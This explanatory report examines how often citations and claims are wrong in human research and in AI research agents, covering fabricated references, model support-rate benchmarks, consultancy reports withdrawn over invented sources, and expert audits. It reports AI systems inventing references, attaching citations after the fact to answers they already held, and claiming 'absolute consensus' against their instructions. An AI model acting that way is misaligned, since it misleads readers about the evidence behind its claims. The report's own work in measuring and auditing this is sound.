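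Most of these errors were probably votes to keep studies that didn't belong, which waste time but don't remove evidence, so the error rate doesn't mean that the reviews lost a tenth of the evidence. One vote was enough to send a study on to full-text reading. About 18.1% of the records went on to that stage and only 5.5% reached the final list, so at least one reviewer had voted to keep each of the other 12.6%. With two votes per record, that accounts for at least 6.3 of the 10.76 percentage points. If both reviewers wrongly reject a study, the review loses it, and this method can't detect the loss. The otto-SR study later compared human and AI screening more directly.

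After choosing the studies, reviewers copy out the results. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found six studies of how well reviewers do this. One compared three reviews of the same eight trials and found error rates between 8% and 42%, depending on the review and the outcome. The errors changed the pooled relative risks by only 0.01 to 0.05. The researchers treated their own review as correct, so some of these "errors" may have been legitimate differences of judgment.

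Another team recalculated the results of two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, they found an error in at least one of the two trials. In a third study, a statistician checked the reviews of one group within Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews, and found errors in half. All of the errors changed the summary numbers, but according to the study, none changed a review's conclusions.

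Experience made little difference. Beginners made errors in about 24% of the items they extracted, and highly experienced reviewers in about 25%, so credentials would have been little help to Goldman's novice. Having two reviewers extract the data independently helped more. They made fewer errors than when one extracted and the other only checked, but took 49 minutes longer on average.

### Mistakes in machine-learning papers

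Authors also make mistakes in their formulas, tables and calculations, which quotation studies don't cover. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for such mistakes in 2,500 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal. One pass searched for mistakes and another tried to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

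The researchers examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To see what the checker missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. Using both figures, the true average would be

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper

This is only a rough estimate. The 316 flags all came from papers the checker suspected of a serious mistake, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The people who judged the flags had also built the checker.

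Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a typo in a formula or a reference to the wrong table. However, the checker found at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of the papers, depending on where they appeared. Neither figure is an error rate per claim, because nobody counted the claims in the papers.

The average number of flagged mistakes at NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. By 2025 many researchers were writing with language models, so some of the recent mistakes may have come from the models. Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the software company GPTZero had found more than 100 AI-invented citations in papers accepted at the conference.

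### AI output under human names

Baethge and Jergas pooled quotations from articles published in 2022 or earlier, and they suspect that their estimate may be among the last that AI has barely affected. An audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 gives some idea of what has happened since. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that don't exist. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), software compared the title in each reference with the database record for its identifier. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated if none had it. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) adds that an AI step separated real fabrications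 from harmless differences such as abbreviated titles.

According to an audit reported in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), about one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the figure was one paper in 458, and among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. The rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

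Fabrication is still rare compared with ordinary misquotation. The audit found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000, while roughly one quotation in six misstates its source or cites it secondhand. The true number of invented references is probably higher. About 91% of the audit's detections were correct, but the researchers didn't estimate how many it missed. They also excluded references without PubMed identifiers, according to Practical Neurology, and an invented paper may well lack one.

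The audit couldn't determine who or what had invented the references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a separate study of citations that match no known work, addresses this problem by measuring how common they were before language models and attributing only the later excess to AI. If 2023 is a rough baseline for the *Lancet* figures, about nine-tenths of the early-2026 rate is excess. AI writing tools are the obvious explanation, especially since papers appear months after submission. But paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may also have become more active, and changes in the database's journal coverage could have contributed.

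Consulting firms have been caught with false references too. In July 2025, an Australian government department published a Deloitte report on the computer system that automates welfare penalties. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, drew attention to the errors, according to Newsday (2025). Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and refunded just over A$97,000 of the contract of about A$440,000, as CFO Dive reported.

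Deloitte wrote in the corrected version that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations, according to Fortune (2025), and the department agreed that the report's substance was unchanged. That may be true, but if the findings hold without the invented papers, those citations were never evidence for them. By then, Fortune was reporting a second case, involving a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

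KPMG published *Total Experience*, a study of how companies use AI agents to serve customers, in October 2025. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations and found that only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 were garbled versions of real sources, and the remaining 12 were too vague to trace. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed the report's claims about them. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*.

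GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and false citations, and it used the investigation to promote that software, so it had a commercial reason to find fault. But it published its verdict on each citation beside the closest real source, so readers can check its work. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*, the Financial Times verified the errors. The evidence that AI caused the errors is weaker. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system used and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed.

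GPTZero could match 33 of the citations to a source. It rated 12 as supporting the report's claim, 7 as partly supporting it and 14 (42%) as not supporting it. One of the 14 was a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company, which was cited for the company's use of AI agents but didn't mention AI. The reference for Škoda's voice assistant had the wrong title and date, but the real page still supported the claim. The reference for UBS had the right title, but the article didn't describe the AI agents it was cited for.

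The KPMG figure is weak evidence about consultants in general, because GPTZero was searching for reports with false citations, not drawing a random sample. None of the research above sampled consultants' reports or journalists' briefs, so it gives no error rate for either. There is little evidence on review articles because most quotation studies looked at original research, although the students who labeled 3,063 citations found similar error rates in both. Systematic reviews have measured error rates for screening and extraction, but not for the finished report. Anyone who claims that an AI agent is more accurate than a consultant would first have to check a fair sample of consultants' reports, along with the interviews and client data that outsiders can't see.

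## Whether the cited sources support the claims

People who check quotations in medical journals mostly want to know whether the source supports the sentence. People checking an AI-written report also need to know whether the source exists, whether it is about the same subject as the claim, and whether the AI system wrote the claim before looking for a source.

A citation can fail to lead to a real source even when the research behind the claim is sound. Suppose an agent reads Eastmere's evaluation of its free buses and correctly writes that boardings on six routes rose by 23%, but cites a web address that has never existed. The claim came from a real document that supports it, but the reader can't find it.

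A source can be off topic and still support the claim. If one line of Eastmere's parks budget mentions the 23%, the budget is a reasonable source for the number, though a check on topic alone would reject it. More often, a source is on topic but doesn't support the claim. The town's evaluation is about free buses, but it doesn't support the claim that free fares raised ridership by 23% across the town.

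The source cited for a true claim may not support it. *FACTUM* (2026), a paper on detecting false citations, gives the example of a model that states a correct fact but cites a document that conflicts with it. A reader who checks that citation may doubt a true claim.

Readers can't tell from the finished text whether a claim was drawn from its source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that receives a document about the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The sentence and citation would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from its training and then picked a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

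Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This report uses "citation faithfulness" more loosely to mean the share of cited claims that the cited source supports, wherever the claims came from.

For claims the reader doesn't check, it matters whether an agent took the claim from a document or wrote it first and then looked for a source. A reader who opens every link may not care, because a document that says Berlin is Germany's capital is equally good evidence either way. An agent that starts from documents can correct what it learned in training when the documents disagree. If it writes first, it can find a page to support many false claims and may ignore the pages that contradict them. People do this too, when they write a sentence from memory and then search for a paper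 to cite.

### Citations chosen after the answer

Researchers have to experiment on a model to tell whether it drew its answer from the source it cites or post-rationalized, adding the citation to an answer it already had. Wallat and colleagues copied part of a model's answer into a document it hadn't cited, ran the model again, and counted how often it now cited that document. They concluded that the model had post-rationalized up to 57% of its citations.

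*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on smaller models and added a control. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

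The control showed that one version of the test did not measure post-rationalization. In that version, the researchers added the words to a passage they had chosen because the model already cited it for another sentence. The model therefore cited the passage 100% of the time without the added words, so citing it 79% to 90% of the time with them is not evidence of post-rationalization. In a version without this flaw, the citation moved for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

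Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, and in one agent slightly more often. The test could detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a small improvement is still possible.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by copying its internal activity from one run into another. Its decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. When they amplified the components involved, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed. In this model, at least, citing a source is partly separate from working out the answer.

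These rates don't apply to commercial research agents, which use far larger models and choose their own documents. A citation that doesn't change also doesn't prove that the model used the passage. Both methods require access to the model, so a reader with only the report can't use them.

### Working links without support

Researchers can check finished reports for the other three properties. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, did so for 14 models in May 2026. The researchers, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave each model a web search tool and drew on 130 research questions from two existing test sets. Software extracted every link from the resulting reports, along with the sentences it belonged to, and ran three tests:

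- **Link Works:** the software tries to open the page.
- **Relevant Content:** an automated judge decides whether the page and the claim are about the same topic.
- **Fact Check:** an automated judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the page.

The first column of figures shows how often each model managed to produce a report with valid citations at all.

| Model | Cited report produced | Link works | Relevant | Supported |
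|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
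| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all models except the three open-source ones (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B), at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but only 39% to 77% of the citations supported the claims. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, yet the judge found that fewer than half of its citations supported the claims. A reader who only checks whether a few links open will learn almost nothing about whether the sources support the claims.

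Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet improved by 7 points between versions.

The comparison also seems to rest on fewer than the full 130 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a cited report for 83.3% of its questions, which matches 25 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. All 14 figures in that column fit 30 questions per model, or a multiple such as 60 or 120.

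### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues then limited two of the models to different numbers of tool calls (single uses of a tool such as web search). The table shows the share of citations that passed the Fact Check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
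| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper describes this as an average drop of about 42%, but the figure is in percentage points, averaging a 61.9-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22.1-point drop for Opus 4.6. In relative terms, GPT-5.4's support rate fell by 79% and Opus 4.6's by 28%. At every depth, at least 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

Some of these percentages may come from very few citations. A score of 78.6% could be 11 supported citations out of 14, and 80.0% could be 8 out of 10. Even with samples that small, chance would be unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's fall. It could explain the gap between Opus 4.6's first and last figures, but the nearly steady decline between them makes that less likely.

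Onweller and colleagues suspect information overload, where a model attaches facts to the wrong page more easily when it has more pages to combine. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence for this in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* They found that the parts of a research system that summarize one document at a time make few mistakes, while most of the other parts make many. Agents may also be filling gaps, as in the airport report Yu and colleagues described.

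This doesn't mean readers should ask for less research. A report based on two tool calls may support its claims well because it makes only a few safe ones. Longer reports also contain more sound sentences that the scoring rules could wrongly fail.

### How the scoring rules affect the result

A citation passes the Fact Check if the cited page supports the claim or is consistent with it. It fails if the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it, or leaves the judge uncertain. GPT-5.4's pass rate was 47.7%, but many of the claims that failed may be true, and some may have come from a page that the model read but didn't cite.

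The judge may also have missed support that was there. For the relevance test, the software kept only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper gives no such limit for the Fact Check, but it says both judges received the same page content. If the cut applied to both, a figure on page 12 of a government report would have counted as missing. Deeper searches may turn up more long documents, and the cut would then explain part of the decline with depth.

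When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software also applies it to all the preceding uncited sentences in that passage. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, to a page that supports only the last sentence. The software would count one supported sentence out of four, while a reader who takes the link to cover only the last sentence would count one out of one. The rule is reasonable, since writers often put a single reference at the end of a paragraph, but the software will sometimes count a source as failing to support sentences it was never meant to support.

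Sentences with several links have a different problem, because the software tests each page separately. If a sentence compares Eastmere with another town and cites one page for each, neither page supports the whole sentence, so both citations may fail even though the pages together support it.

Most of these rules make the support figures too low, by an amount nobody has measured. They are less likely to explain the differences between models, since the same rules applied to every model. However, they would lower the figure more for a model that often puts one link at the end of a long paragraph than for one that cites every sentence. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to align it with human judgment.

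### Why other tests give such different figures

A year earlier, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu et al., 2025) reported much better citations. *Cited but Not Verified* later took some of its questions from that benchmark's 100 tasks. An automated judge listed each report's linked statements, merged those that took the same fact from the same page, and decided whether the page supported each one. It found support for 78.0% of citations from OpenAI's deep-research agent, 81.4% from Google's, 83.6% from xAI's and 90.2% from Perplexity's.

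Part of the gap must come from differences between the systems, because Du and colleagues tested finished products, while Onweller and colleagues put models into their own agent. The way claims were collected probably matters too, because a judge that looks for statements with a link is likely to skip many of the uncited sentences that the later software assigned to a link.

The number of citations differed even more than their accuracy. Google's agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, while Perplexity's averaged 31. Given the accuracy figures, a typical Google report would have had about 25 unsupported citations and a typical Perplexity report about 3.

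People who checked the same OpenAI product by hand were less impressed. Keplinger and colleagues asked five agents to write a review of dermatology literature. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent led to an identifiable source and about 70% were completely correct, but more than half of its cited statements contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation. An automated judge that gives only a yes or no may miss a subtle inaccuracy or accept the source as close enough.

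Keplinger and colleagues also found fake authors or titles in roughly 47% to 50% of the references from Google's and Perplexity's agents. This is consistent with the figures for working links, because a web address can be right while the author and title printed next to it are wrong. The KPMG report had the same problem with its reference for Škoda's voice assistant.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested only whether web addresses were real. It counted an address as hallucinated if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Across ten models and agents from 2025 or earlier, 5% to 18% of addresses didn't load, and 3% to 13% counted as hallucinated. Google's agent had the highest rate of both. About 10% of the addresses from OpenAI's agent didn't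 load, but most of those had once worked.

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds. However, the archive is incomplete, and a real page it never saved also counts as hallucinated, which pushes the rates up. They also tested addresses from existing reports, some probably many months old, so pages had time to disappear. That may be one reason *Cited but Not Verified*, which tested newer models, found fewer dead links.

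Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of links that didn't load fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visitors. The repair may also encourage post-rationalization, because a model that replaces a dead link in a finished sentence is looking for a page to match a claim it has already made.

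The citation scores in *DRACO*, which range from 42% to 65%, mostly measure whether a report cites suitable primary sources, not whether the sources support its claims. They are based on about five criteria per task. A report that cites an accurate news story instead of a company's own accounts can lose points even if the story fully supports the claim. *DRACO*'s scores also depend heavily on the judge. The best system's overall score fell from 70.5% to 50.4% when GPT-5.2 did the grading.

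Hirsch and colleagues use another measure, citation recall, which also counts claims that need a citation but have none. Suppose a report makes 100 claims that need a source and cites one for 60 of them, and the cited sources support 48 of those 60. Its citation faithfulness is 48/60, or 80%, but its citation recall is 48/100, or 48%. An agent can improve its faithfulness by leaving doubtful claims uncited, so a reader should want both numbers.

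The automated judge gave each sentence one of six labels, such as "hallucination" or "insufficient citations". On 50 sentences, it agreed with the final human label 76% of the time. Because the judge is wrong about one sentence in four, its errors could easily produce a gap of a few points between two research systems.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Newer tools copy text from their sources very accurately. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Each tool had to produce a supporting quotation from every article. Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) gave 100 quotations and Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) gave 101, all of which matched the articles word for word. Google's NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101.

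The tools were much worse at judging whether an article discussed the plume substantially or only mentioned it. Of the 102 articles, 84 mention it only in passing, but the tools classified between 40% and 79% of those 84 as substantial discussions. An agent working from such notes could cite dozens of articles as research on the plume, each with a genuine quotation, even though most of them barely discuss it.

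Each of the three tools also wrote a synthesis of the articles. Two experts who didn't know which tool had written which text gave the syntheses average scores between 3.6 and 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy. The tools invented no references, but NotebookLM's synthesis attributed a sentence to a published article when it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. All three overstated the agreement in the literature, and one claimed "absolute consensus", although their instructions had forbidden them to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

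*MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) tested an agent that reads physics papers to find how the magnetic moments in a material are arranged. An automated judge compared each claim with the abstract of the paper it cited. When Claude Sonnet 5 answered from memory, the abstract contradicted the claim for 17% of the citations that the judge could check. This fell to 5% with the results of a single search, and to 7% with the full agent, which could search repeatedly and read whole papers.

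The difference between 5% and 7% is within the margin of error, so the extra searching did no clear harm here. This is some evidence that more research doesn't always make citations worse. But the agent was filling in a structured answer about one material, where it is harder to mix up sources than in a long report.

The 7% also measures something different from the Fact Check failures, because Sun and Peng counted abstracts that didn't mention the claim separately from those that contradicted it. Their judge was somewhat lenient and was wrong on 8 of 31 hard cases, most often because it accepted a specific claim when the abstract was more general. When Sun and Peng repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the full agent's total scores were 0.83 to 0.85, about the same as the 0.84 with Sonnet 5, though citations make up only 15% of that score.

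Neither study measured support in long reports written from the open web, the kind most users of research agents receive. The May figures seem to be the latest for such reports, and the models they cover have since had several successors.

### Comparing these rates with human authors

*Cited but Not Verified* reports that 39% to 77% of AI citations are supported. Taken at face value, this means that 23% to 61% lack support, compared with an error rate of 16.9% for quotations in medical journals, so AI would be much worse than human authors. *DeepResearch Bench* implies AI failure rates of 10% to 22%, which would make AI about as good as human authors. The conclusion therefore depends on which test one chooses.

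Neither comparison is fair, because the human and AI figures come from different kinds of judges who defined errors differently. Differences like these partly explain why one estimate for human authors reached 34%. The AI tests also mostly involve web pages and may count sentences that had no citation of their own.

*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) used the same automated judge to rate references chosen by humans and by automated systems. The judge rated 51% of the references in human papers as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for the best systems. But it assessed whether the references were relevant to the topic, not whether they supported the claims. The systems ranked papers by relevance, whereas human authors also cite papers for other reasons, such as to credit a method they borrowed. The human authors also cited their direct collaborators 2.5 times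 as often as the best systems did, which is harder to defend.

A fair study would have human experts working without AI answer the same questions as AI agents. The researchers would split all the reports into single claims by the same rule, then pair human and AI claims on the same point, such as the effect of free fares on ridership. Without this pairing, an author who sticks to easy claims would look more accurate.

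Two specialists would compare each claim with the full text of its source. They shouldn't see the rest of the report, since its style might reveal who wrote it. For the same reason, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave the three syntheses a uniform citation format before the experts read them. The specialists would mark each claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or not mentioned, and decide whether any error was major. A third specialist would settle disagreements. Claims that needed a citation but had none would be counted separately.

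Such a study would need to be fairly large. Suppose the true error rates are 16.9% for humans and 12% for AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.169 × 0.831 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.169 − 0.12)² ≈ 800

claims from each side. Errors also tend to cluster, because a careless author makes several in one report. If the researchers took 20 claims from each report and the correlation between errors in the same report was 0.05, they would need about twice as many claims, or roughly 80 reports per side. An automated judge could do much of this work more cheaply, but only after people had measured its mistakes on human and AI reports separately, in case it favors text that resembles its own.

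### Faithful citations to worthless sources

Suppose an agent writes a report on free buses that cites 40 pages. The pages all exist, are about free buses and support the claims, and the agent read them before writing, so the report passes every test. Thirty are blog posts and AI-written travel pages that repeat a press release from a company that sells bus-management software, and the other ten are the company's own pages. The company claims in the press release that free fares doubled ridership in Eastmere, but that figure came from a faulty passenger counter, so the report's main conclusion is false even though its citation faithfulness is 100%.

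Some of the pages that research agents find are AI-generated. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that Allaham and Diakopoulos found about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines were AI-generated. Such pages aren't always wrong, but 30 pages that copy one another provide no more evidence than one.

Respectable sources can also be wrong. One of the syntheses that Al Kalbani and colleagues examined described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer of air. Several of the journal articles describe it the same way, so checking the sentence against any of them would not reveal the error. But in the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

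## Whether the claims are true

In February 2025, OpenAI advertised its new research agent with a sample report on smartphones. One table gave iPhones 69% of the Japanese market and Android phones 31%, citing two data sites, Statcounter and Statista. When the technology analyst Benedict Evans checked those sources in *The Deep Research problem*, he found that Statcounter hadn't shown 69% for more than a year, and that Statista's numbers, which came from the research firm Kantar, were almost the reverse of the report's.

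| | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample report | 69% | 31% |
| Kantar, via Statista | 36% | 63% |
| Survey by a Japanese regulator | 47% | 53% |

Evans pointed out that a number can appear in the sources and still be wrong. Even if the agent had copied Kantar's 36% correctly, the figure would have been 11 points too low, assuming the regulator's survey is accurate.

It was also unclear what the table measured. "Adoption" could mean sales, phones in use, time spent on them or spending on apps, and a figure can be correct for only some of these. Statcounter measures web traffic, which favors iPhones because people use expensive phones more than cheap ones.

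Evans concluded that he can't trust a table with even a few mistakes, because he would have to check every number. Hardly any human report would meet that standard either, since about one in six quotations in medical journals is wrong. A fairer complaint is that the table didn't mark the Japanese row as doubtful. The agent is also nearly two years old, so the example doesn't show how often current systems make this kind of mistake.

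Citation faithfulness alone doesn't determine the claim error rate. Let f be the share of cited claims that the sources support, a the share of those supported claims that are true, and b the share of the unsupported ones that are true. The error rate among cited claims is then

f(1 − a) + (1 − f)(1 − b)

In an example with invented figures, one agent cites whatever ranks first in a search, so f is 90% but a is only 85%. Another uses official statistics but often links to the wrong page, so f is 70% and a is 98%. If b is 80% for both, 15.5% of the first agent's claims are false, compared with 7.4% of the second's. The second agent is more accurate despite being less faithful, though its readers will have more trouble confirming its true claims.

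Research agents sometimes adopt false conclusions from misleading sources. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* when they tested three agents, including Google's, using 5,933 credible-looking but misleading documents they had generated. Yet models that judged the documents separately consistently classified them as misleading. Adding checks before and after the research made the agents adopt false conclusions less often, but didn't prevent it.

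### Specialists looking for planted errors

One way to check a report's claims is to have specialists compare them with everything published on the subject. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well specialists can do this. They recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory who had published on the topics they would check. The students wrote research questions, and agents from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project answered them. Each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about and judged around 40 claims from each.

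Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 that they already knew to be true or false. They had made 120 of them false by altering sentences from the reports. For example, one report estimated that about one soil bacterium in 1,000 carried a certain kind of antibiotic-resistance gene, and the researchers changed this to one in 300. Another report named persistence as one factor in language learners' listening scores, and the researchers changed this to the primary factor. The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed in the cited sources.

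The students first worked alone. In three more rounds, an AI checker examined the same claims and had to give evidence wherever it disagreed with the current verdict. The students then decided which side had the better case. The checker was stronger in each round.

| | Hidden claims judged correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 87 of 143 | 60.8% |
| After the first checker | 115 | 80.4% |
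| After the second checker | 122 | 85.3% |
| After the third checker | 130 | 90.9% |
| Rejecting every claim unread | 120 | 83.9% |

The last row shows the main limit of the test. The researchers aimed to make four in five of the hidden claims false, and the final share was slightly higher, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored higher than the specialists working alone. That person would be useless as a checker, but rejecting true claims barely lowers the score because the test contained so few of them. The test mostly measures how many planted errors people catch. If the students judged all 23 true claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 errors on their own, or 53%. If they got all 23 wrong, they caught 87, or 73%. After the third checker, they caught at least 107, or 89%.

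The students didn't simply copy the AI. They got 115 of the hidden claims right after reading the first checker's arguments, while the checker itself got 104 right. On 40 claims the student had been wrong and the checker was right, and the student switched to the correct verdict on 32. On another 23 the student had been right and the checker was wrong, and the student switched to the wrong verdict on only 4. But both had been wrong about 16 claims, and the students corrected none of them, so this kind of audit can't find an error that the specialist and the checker share.

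Excluding the planted errors, 27.0% of the sampled claims lacked adequate support in the published literature. The researchers chose claims that were important or that an AI had flagged as doubtful, so this figure isn't the error rate for the reports as a whole. They also counted inconclusive claims as unsupported, and failed a whole sentence if any part of it failed. The reports came from 2025 models, and nobody ran the same test on human-written reports.

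One of the real errors concerned a study of language students that found a correlation of 0.798 between their emotions about achievement and their engagement. The AI report gave the correct number but said it was for positive emotions such as hope, and added that negative emotions reduced participation. The study hadn't separated positive emotions from negative ones.

### Data, literature and interpretation

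Kosmos is an AI system that takes a dataset and a research goal, then spends up to 12 hours analyzing the data and reading papers before it writes its reports. In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports. They couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to reproduce each result themselves or search the literature. This tested whether the statements were true, not whether the citations supported them.

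The paper gives only percentages, but these are the counts that fit them:

| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations, which combine the data with the literature to explain what the data mean, were the least accurate claims. They also matter most, because they usually contain the conclusion that a reader will act on. A town council that reads that boardings on six routes rose by 23% mainly wants to know whether free fares caused the rise. Because a report has relatively few interpretations, the overall accuracy of 79.4% makes its conclusions look more reliable than they are.

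In one run, Kosmos analyzed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice. Its estimates for the 15 most important chemicals matched those of the original human team almost perfectly. Kosmos then concluded that the brains weren't making more of certain molecules from scratch. The data weren't enough to establish this, because they showed how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the brain was producing it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion isn't definitive.

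The audit covered only 19 interpretations, so the true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 36% and 77%. Edison Scientific, the company that built Kosmos, also ran the study and chose the three reports as representative. The *DeepFact* results suggest that the scientists may have missed some errors. The scientists may also have rejected correct statements they couldn't reproduce.

### When the answer key is wrong

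These audits assume that the graders know better than the system. That assumption failed in a recent physics test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers were found to be right.

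Errors in official answers are common enough to distort test scores. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a well-known set of very hard questions. The official answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of them. A system that never made a mistake would therefore have scored about 84% on the 99 questions.

Correcting the answer key can also bias a score upward. Researchers tend to recheck an answer when a strong system disagrees with it, so they are likely to miss a mistake that the system and the expert both made. Chandra and colleagues also ran each agent only once. Even ignoring mistakes in the key, a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 90% to nearly 100%.

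The physicists could grade a system that outperformed them because checking a calculation is often easier than producing it. The problems had numerical answers, and when two answers differed, an expert could go back through the steps. *DeepFact* relied on the same advantage when it asked students to compare two arguments rather than search for all the evidence themselves.

A similar review exposed mistakes in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that researchers use to test automated fact-checkers. The *DeepFact* checker disagreed with SciFact's labels on 29 of 188 claims. In 12 of the 29, Huang and colleagues found that the evidence supplied with the claim didn't justify the label. One claim labeled as true was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind it had found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but a rare mutation was more frequent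 in the women with cancer.

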